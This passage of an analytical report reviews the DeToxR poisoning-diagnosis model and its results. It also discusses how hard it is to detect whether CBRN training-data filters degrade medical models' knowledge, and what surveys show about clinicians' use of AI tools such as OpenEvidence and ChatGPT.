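The models in those studies were mostly general ones. In *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology*, Oberländer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026) trained a model, DeToxR, specifically to work out what a poisoned patient has taken. The team is based at the Technical University of Munich and includes staff of the city's poison centre.

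The data came from 870 patients at one Munich hospital between 2014 and 2022, all of whom had taken a mixture of drugs. Doctors often have to treat such patients before laboratory results arrive. The patients may be unconscious, or they may not mention a drug because they fear the police.

For each patient, DeToxR receives a single text prompt containing age and sex, vital signs, symptoms such as vomiting or seizures, and facts such as whether the patient arrived in a coma. It also gets the written history, which can include the ambulance crew's account of the scene, along with the physical examination, the findings of the heart tracing, and any drugs that the patient reportedly took. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers yes or no for each of 14 classes of substance:

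- opiates, methadone, buprenorphine, and fentanyl or tramadol
- benzodiazepines and related sleeping pills, pregabalin, and GHB or its precursor GBL
- cocaine, amphetamines or MDMA, and cathinones or other new psychoactive substances
- THC, synthetic cannabinoids, ketamine and LSD

The team built DeToxR by training Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open-weight general model, with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same case (three in this experiment), and a formula gives each one a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that earned higher rewards than the others. The laboratory results are enough to score an answer, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

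The main part of the reward is the F1 score for the patient:

R = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of substances correctly identified, FP is the number wrongly reported, and FN is the number missed. Suppose a patient has taken heroin, a benzodiazepine and pregabalin. If the model identifies two of the three and reports nothing else, the reward is 4/5, or 0.8. If it also wrongly reports cocaine, the reward falls to 4/6, or 0.67. Missed and wrongly reported substances lower the reward equally. If the patient has taken no substances and the model reports none, it gets the full reward of 1. The model can get up to one more point for formatting its answer correctly.

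This reward suits the data, but it weights every substance equally. It penalizes missing a trace of THC as much as missing fentanyl, which could stop the patient's breathing. A version that included nerve agents would need a heavier penalty for missing one.

Oberländer and colleagues used 50% of the cases for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 30% for the final test. The table gives micro-averages, which pool every prediction for every patient. Recall is the share of the substances present that a method found, and precision is the share of the substances it named that were present.

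| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the reported list of drugs | 48.8% | 36.1% | 75.3% |
| Small neural network, structured data only | 57.6% | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| XGBoost, structured data only | 56.4% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.8% | 38.9% | 65.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 50.6% | 43.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, before training | 52.6% | 45.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning | 58.9% | 52.3% | 67.3% |
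| DeToxR | 63.7% | 63.9% | 63.5% |

Without special training, gpt-oss-20b did no better overall than accepting the reported list as correct, and MedGemma's medical training gave it little advantage. Both did worse than simple statistical methods that couldn't process the written notes, the same result as in the Nigerian clinics. DeToxR outperformed every other method, mainly through higher recall, but it produced more false alarms than most of them.

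Part of the gain probably comes from learning which drugs are common in Munich. Benzodiazepines turned up in 465 of the 870 patients, pregabalin in 384, THC in 329 and opiates in 251. A rule that ignored the patient and always named those four classes would make 3,480 predictions across the whole dataset. Of these, 1,429 would be correct, out of 2,347 substances actually present, giving

F1 = 2 × 1,429 / (3,480 + 2,347) ≈ 49%

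That is as good as gpt-oss-20b. But on the macro-average, which gives all 14 classes equal weight, the rule would score only about 16%, against 47.6% for gpt-oss-20b and 59.9% for DeToxR. The models were therefore using the details of each case, but a good micro-average depends a lot on knowing the local drug market.

The same caution applies to the comparison with a human expert. One toxicologist assessed 25 of the test cases and scored 47.3% on the micro-average, while DeToxR scored 64.4%. DeToxR found 19 substances that the toxicologist missed, and the toxicologist found three that DeToxR missed. But DeToxR also raised 15 false alarms where the toxicologist correctly said no, while the toxicologist raised six where DeToxR was correct. Unlike DeToxR, the toxicologist had not trained on hundreds of labelled cases from the same unit. A toxicologist may also think mainly about what is making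 the patient ill, whereas the laboratory results include substances such as cannabis smoked days earlier.

For response knowledge, DeToxR's list of classes matters more than the scores. The model can't answer "nerve agent" because none of its 14 classes covers one. In a published sample of its reasoning, it treats pinpoint pupils as strong evidence of opiates, which was reasonable for a known heroin user in Munich. The man from the loading bay also has pinpoint pupils, but the best answer DeToxR could give for him would be no to all 14 classes.

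Earlier systems had a similar focus on everyday poisons. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, 2025) reviews one that distinguished eight common drugs using about 200,000 poison-centre records. ToxNet, from the same Munich university, was trained on more than 780,000 recorded calls and did better than clinicians experienced in toxicology. Another system, based on hand-built logical rules, matched two toxicologists on easier cases but did worse on the hard ones.

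Extending DeToxR to rare agents would require laboratory-confirmed cases. The Munich hospital saw only four ketamine cases in eight years, so it is unlikely to see many sarin cases. Patients poisoned by organophosphate pesticides would be a practical substitute for sarin patients because they show the same signs.

### Why these scores reveal little about filters

It is unclear whether the developers of most of the systems in these tests use CBRN filters. The table uses the same labels as the earlier comparison of medical models.

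| Test | Main ability tested | CBRN filter on the models' training data |
|---|---|---|
| Armitage, Category A agents | Recognition | Not established |
| Nguyen and colleagues, early outbreak reports | Recognition, with a hint | Not established |
| Nigerian clinics | Recognition | Not established |
| Brown and colleagues, rare poisonings | Recognition, some treatment | Reported for GPT-4o, if that is what "GPT 4.0" means; otherwise not established |
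| Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos, organophosphates | Recall | Not established |
| Nogué-Xarau and colleagues, Spanish exams | Mostly recall | Not established |
| *Healthy LLMs?*, UK guidance | Recall | Not established |
| Surana and colleagues, hazardous chemicals | Recall | Reported for GPT-4o; otherwise not established |
| Zhu and colleagues, ward round records | Summarising and extending notes | Not established |
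| Oberländer and colleagues, mixed overdoses | Recognition | Reported for gpt-oss-20b; not reported for MedGemma; not established for Qwen3 |

Even where a filter is certain, a score is informative only if losing the rare knowledge would have changed it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(lost | result) = P(lost) × P(result | lost) / P(result)

The Munich results for gpt-oss-20b don't show what it knows about sarin. Suppose there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that a filter removed a model's knowledge of nerve agents, and the model then does well on a test of heroin, pregabalin and paracetamol. A CBRN filter has no reason to remove pages on those drugs, so the model would be just as likely to do well with or without its knowledge of nerve agents. The chance that it lost that knowledge is therefore still 10%.

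A wrong answer to a question about oximes is some evidence that the filter removed that knowledge, but small models get many obscure facts wrong anyway. If the model would answer wrongly 80% of the time when the filter had removed the knowledge and 40% of the time when it had not, a wrong answer would raise the probability of a loss from 10% to about 18%. Weak general knowledge, an ambiguous question or a failed search would still be more likely explanations.

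The ward round results could easily be mistaken for damage from a CBRN filter. GPT-5.1's records scored 0.45 points below the physicians' for drug poisoning, about 1 point below for pesticides and 1.7 below for biological toxins, but slightly above for gas poisoning. A CBRN filter would be expected to produce roughly this pattern, with the largest losses in pesticides and toxins.

But DeepSeek also did worst against the physicians on biological toxins, though by only 0.3 points, so those cases may have been harder for models. The team also ran GPT-5.1 through its public website but DeepSeek through a programming interface with controlled settings. GPT-5.1 lost some marks for putting the right diagnosis in the wrong part of the record, which a filter would not cause.

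A better test would include poisons that are as rare as nerve agents but have no history as weapons. If a model did much worse on the nerve agents, rarity alone wouldn't explain the difference, and a filter would be a more plausible cause. The testers could also describe the same patient twice, changing only the named poison from a pesticide to sarin. Atropine is the first drug in both cases, so a model that answered both questions but gave the right dose only for the pesticide would have the general knowledge but lack the link between sarin and its treatment.

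## Whether clinicians use these tools

A gap in a medical model's knowledge can harm patients only if clinicians rely on that model. Most US doctors now use some kind of AI, but surveys of their use conflict. In 2025, HealthLink Dimensions found that 41% of physicians used no AI tools (Medical Economics, *How physicians are really using AI in 2025*, 2025). That October, the physician-founded company Offcall surveyed 1,000 doctors and found that 67% used AI every day (Fierce Healthcare, *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*). Both figures can't be right for the same group of doctors, so the samples or the questions must have differed a lot.

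### What the American Medical Association's 81% includes

The most widely quoted figure comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. According to its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

The full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% as "awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered this question, 72% used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey didn't offer "unsure" as an answer, so it is fairer to compare its 38% with the 72%. That comparison is still inexact because the AMA has since lengthened its list of purposes.

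The 2024 figure has the same problem. The AMA reported 66% for that year, which combined the 48% who used AI with the 18% who were unsure. Researchers have since cited the 66% as if it counted only people who used AI.

Many of the 17 purposes have nothing to do with clinical questions. Doctors who let AI draft visit notes, translate for a patient or answer portal messages count as users. The closest match to looking up an antidote is summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% did, up from 13% in 2024. Another 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Some doctors presumably did both, so between 39% and 56% did at least one. At least 16% of all respondents therefore used AI only for other work.

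The 39% could be too high as a measure of bedside use, since a doctor might summarise research just to keep up with her field. The AMA also didn't report which products respondents used.

Other evidence suggests that doctors use AI less for clinical decisions than for other purposes. FOX 7 Austin's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* (2025) reports on a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, in which fewer than one in five clinicians used AI for clinical decisions. The survey had 2,206 respondents, including nurses, in 109 countries.

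A survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, appears to contradict the AMA's. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites Doximity's finding that 74% of physicians use AI daily. At about the same time, the AMA found that a smaller share used it at all. Doximity's sample was large, at 3,151 US physicians (Doximity, 2026), but the company offers doctors its own AI tools, so it has an interest in showing that AI is popular.

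### ChatGPT leads some surveys and OpenEvidence leads others

The surveys that name products differ on which is most popular. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in the US, the UK, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. Of these physicians, 83% used ChatGPT, 50% used Google's Gemini, 36% used OpenEvidence, and 32% used UpToDate with AI search.

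Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, found nearly the reverse at one large teaching hospital in Atlanta. In August 2025, they sent a survey to all 70 of the hospital's hospitalists (clinicians who look after admitted patients), including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 54 replied. Of the 36 who used AI in clinical work, 28 mainly used OpenEvidence and four mainly used ChatGPT.

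OpenEvidence was also well ahead in Offcall's survey, where 45% of respondents used it, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. These figures come from a New York Times story that the Miami Herald published as *Have a thorny medical question?* in June 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, reported by EMARKETER | 1,165 physicians, March 2026 | Any use, with several tools allowed | 83% | 36% |
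| Offcall, reported by Miami Herald | 1,000 physicians, October 2025 | Use, not further defined | Just over 15% | 45% |
| Bagla and colleagues | 54 clinicians at one hospital, August–September 2025 | The one tool used most | 7% | 52% |

The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. The four figures in the seven-country survey add up to 201%, so physicians named at least two tools on average. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to polish a letter once a month and searches OpenEvidence ten times a day would count once for each. Bagla and colleagues recorded only each doctor's main tool, so they would count her only for OpenEvidence.

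Geography probably explains some of the rest, because OpenEvidence markets its service only to US clinicians. If nearly all its users in the seven-country survey were American, the share of American respondents using it would be

36% ÷ (share of respondents who were American)

If half the sample was from the US, that would be 72%, and if two-thirds was, it would be 54%. EMARKETER doesn't say how many respondents came from each country or who ran the survey. So OpenEvidence could be more popular than ChatGPT among American doctors, but the 36% doesn't show that it is.

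EMARKETER notes that the 83% could include versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians. The free ChatGPT for Clinicians can't have contributed much, since OpenAI launched it in April, after the survey. Most of these doctors were probably using the public version of ChatGPT, with whatever safeguards OpenAI applies to it.

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* says clinicians tend to rely on tools made for healthcare, but the company has an interest in that conclusion because it owns UpToDate, a medical reference tool. Elsevier, which sells a similar product called ClinicalKey AI, found in a survey that most clinicians who used AI relied on general tools such as ChatGPT. Elsevier's finding deserves more weight because it doesn't help the company sell its product, although the survey dates from 2025 and clinicians' habits have been changing quickly.

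### What physicians chose in the Stanford-Harvard study

Surveys depend on what doctors remember and are willing to admit. A randomised study by researchers mostly at Stanford and Harvard instead recorded what doctors used on particular cases. The study is reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes an experiment from April 2026. OpenEvidence has publicised the study widely.

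In that experiment, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They had to do two cases without AI, could use a GPT-5.4 chat window supplied by the researchers for two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. The free-choice cases produced 202 responses.

According to OpenEvidence (2026), physicians used its service in 22.3% of those responses (about 45) and all other "external" AI chatbots combined in 19.8% (about 40). A difference of five responses could easily be chance, particularly as each physician contributed two responses and could name several tools for each.

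The word "external" also excludes the GPT-5.4 assistant that the researchers supplied, which was probably the most popular AI tool in the experiment. Wu and colleagues report that 72 physicians sent it messages in a total of 222 cases. Each of them had two cases in the part of the study built around the assistant, which accounts for at most 144. If nobody used the assistant where the rules forbade AI, the other 78 or more must have been free-choice cases. Physicians with a free choice would then have used this general assistant in at least 39% of responses, compared with 22% for OpenEvidence.

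This doesn't show that they preferred GPT-5.4, because the study provided the chat window and people tend to use what is in front of them. But the same is true in a hospital, where a link inside the patient's record could affect which product a doctor uses more than the doctor's opinion of the two.

There are other reasons not to treat the 22.3% as a national figure. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists at academic medical centres, and 47 of the 101 physicians already used AI often or daily. The cases came from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Most were puzzling but not urgent, although 21 of the physicians practised emergency medicine.

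### OpenEvidence's own figures

Since late 2025, news reports and company statements have put the share of US doctors who use OpenEvidence at 40% to 65%. Nearly all of these figures come from the company, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of US doctors, about October 2025 | Had signed up | A Bloomberg report, cited in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* |
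| 40% of US doctors | Use it daily | The company's estimate, quoted in AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* |
| 65% of US doctors, April 2026 | Used it during the month | The company, speaking to NBC News, as quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* |
| More than half of US physicians, spring 2026 | "Regular" users | The New York Times, probably from the company |
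| A majority of US physicians, July 2026 | Use it daily, on average | The company's press release |

Daily use implies a habit, but a doctor may register only once, perhaps out of curiosity. The 50% figure counts registrations and the 65% figure counts people who used the service in a single month, although Gizmodo treated the difference as growth. Use may have grown by more than those figures suggest, because some of those who had registered by October had probably stopped using the service.

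The claim that most doctors use OpenEvidence daily is the hardest to accept. If 65% of doctors used it in April and more than half use it on an average day, then at least 50/65, or 77%, of the month's users must use it on an average day. That seems high, because doctors take days off and some rarely see patients. The company may have gained many users between April and July, or it may be using "daily" loosely.

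OpenEvidence told NBC News that its service was used in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April. The New York Times reported 30 million questions and consultations in a month, nearly double the number six months earlier. The two figures may describe the same month in different units. NBC News found that people also use the service to revise for licensing exams, so not every question concerns a patient.

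Wu and colleagues cite an "industry estimate" that in 2025 more than 100 million Americans received care from a physician who had used a clinical AI tool. Their source is a funding announcement from OpenEvidence, which makes such a tool, so the estimate is not independent. It also includes patients whose doctor had used a tool but not for their care.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that use is substantial, but lower than the largest claims. In 2025, OpenEvidence's leaders told Mount Sinai, a New York health system, that a third of its 9,000 doctors used the tool regularly. In Atlanta, 28 of the 54 hospitalists who replied to a survey used OpenEvidence as their main AI tool. But most of the AI users there used AI "rarely", which Bagla and colleagues defined as up to 25% of the time. They didn't specify whether that meant 25% of all patients or only of those for whom the task was relevant,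 so a doctor who consulted OpenEvidence about every baffling case and no others might reasonably have chosen "rarely".

### Little sign of fine-tuned open-weight models

Filtering a base model's training data would most affect medical models that a developer fine-tunes from open weights and a hospital runs without retrieval. No doctor in these surveys reported using one. All 36 AI users in Atlanta mainly used a commercial service. Thirty chose one that retrieves medical sources (28 OpenEvidence, two ClinicalKey AI), and six chose a general assistant (four ChatGPT, one Gemini, one Microsoft Copilot). Wu and colleagues tested MedGemma on their benchmark, but they describe physicians' chosen tools as ranging from reference works to commercial AI products.

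However, the surveys could easily miss these models. A hospital might run a fine-tuned model inside its record system to summarise charts, and the doctor would see only a button marked "summary". In the AMA survey, 9% of respondents didn't know which AI tools their practice offered. Some commercial services may also use fine-tuned open-weight models. OpenEvidence, for example, hasn't made clear which model writes its answers.

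There is even less evidence from outside the US. The seven-country survey included China, France, Germany and Italy, but EMARKETER gives results for only four products, all from American or multinational companies. According to *Physicians need more support to use AI*, many of the 1,049 physicians surveyed in 50 countries and territories in mid-2024 had never used AI in healthcare. Neither survey shows a hospital routinely using a model like MedGPT-oss or Meditron to answer clinical questions.

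That could change, because a hospital that runs such a model itself can keep its patients' records in-house. In the AMA's survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

For now, the knowledge gaps that matter most to patients are probably those in general assistants and retrieval services. US hospital doctors may well use retrieval services more than general assistants for clinical questions, but general assistants seem to be the most widely used tools in the international surveys. The two are getting harder to tell apart, since ChatGPT for Clinicians also searches medical sources.

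### What clinicians consult about a poisoning or a rare infection

None of these surveys covered what doctors consult when they suspect a poisoning, anthrax or botulism, so they can't show whether AI has replaced calling a poison centre, searching a toxicology database or talking to an infectious disease specialist. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence every day for questions about diabetes drugs might still call an expert about a suspected nerve agent.

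The closest thing to direct evidence is an anecdote that Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician at Mount Sinai, told the New York Times. During a night shift in summer 2025, a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, and within seconds the two medical students and the resident working with Gavin were consulting OpenEvidence. This shows doctors in training using AI in an emergency department before a diagnosis, but the story doesn't mention poisoning or whether anyone also called a specialist.

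The only hint of toxicology in Bagla and colleagues' study is "causes of false-positive urine drug screen," which they list among the miscellaneous questions for which hospitalists used AI. They attribute such examples to the respondents in their results section, but they report in their methods section that the questionnaire supplied examples of its own, including the other one they quote, so this one may not have come from a doctor. Even if it did, interpreting a drug test is very different from treating a patient who can't breathe.

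Records of what clinicians type would be better evidence than surveys. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026), a commentary by the physician executive Neha Pathak, describes an analysis of millions of AI sessions on an unnamed medical reference tool. About 40% of searches were about diagnosis, and 18% were for an overview of a condition. The most common specialties were oncology, diabetes and weight management, and mental health. Antibiotics were among the most frequently searched drugs, though presumably mostly for ordinary infections.

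Poisoning isn't among those leading topics, as expected for a rare emergency. If one in 10,000 of OpenEvidence's 30 million monthly questions concerned nerve agents or organophosphates (an invented share), that would be 3,000 questions a month, far more than the number of patients poisoned by nerve agents. Many would come from students, since organophosphate poisoning is a standard exam topic. A count of searches for "sarin" would therefore be weak evidence about emergency care unless it separated searches for exam revision from those about real patients.

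There is better evidence that doctors consult colleagues about infections, although not specifically about dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues drew their cases from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. The ten specialties they chose from among those that primary care doctors consulted most often included infectious diseases but not toxicology. Toxicology's absence is unsurprising because the system is for questions that can wait, and a doctor with a poisoned patient needs an answer immediately. The consultations took place before most doctors had heard of OpenEvidence, so they don't show what the same doctors would do now.

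Among the Atlanta hospitalists who did not use AI, 14 of 18 said they preferred other resources such as PubMed, and two preferred to consult another clinician. Poison centres did not appear in the questionnaire.

A doctor might use both an AI tool and a poison centre. She can call the centre as soon as she suspects a poison, but the doctor treating the man from the loading bay may start with only his symptoms. She might type those into an AI tool first and call the centre if the answer mentions organophosphates. The tool's most important contribution would then be to prompt the call, and the centre could correct any wrong dose the tool gave. If the tool suggested an opioid overdose instead, she might never call.

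Poison centres already record the calls they receive, so they could ask hospital callers whether they had consulted an AI tool first, which one, and what it had advised. This would miss doctors who relied on AI alone, including those whose tool had suggested a diagnosis other than poisoning. To find them, researchers could use hospital records of confirmed poisonings to ask the treating doctors what they had consulted. OpenEvidence and OpenAI could also publish how many verified clinicians ask about drugs such as pralidoxime or botulism antitoxin.
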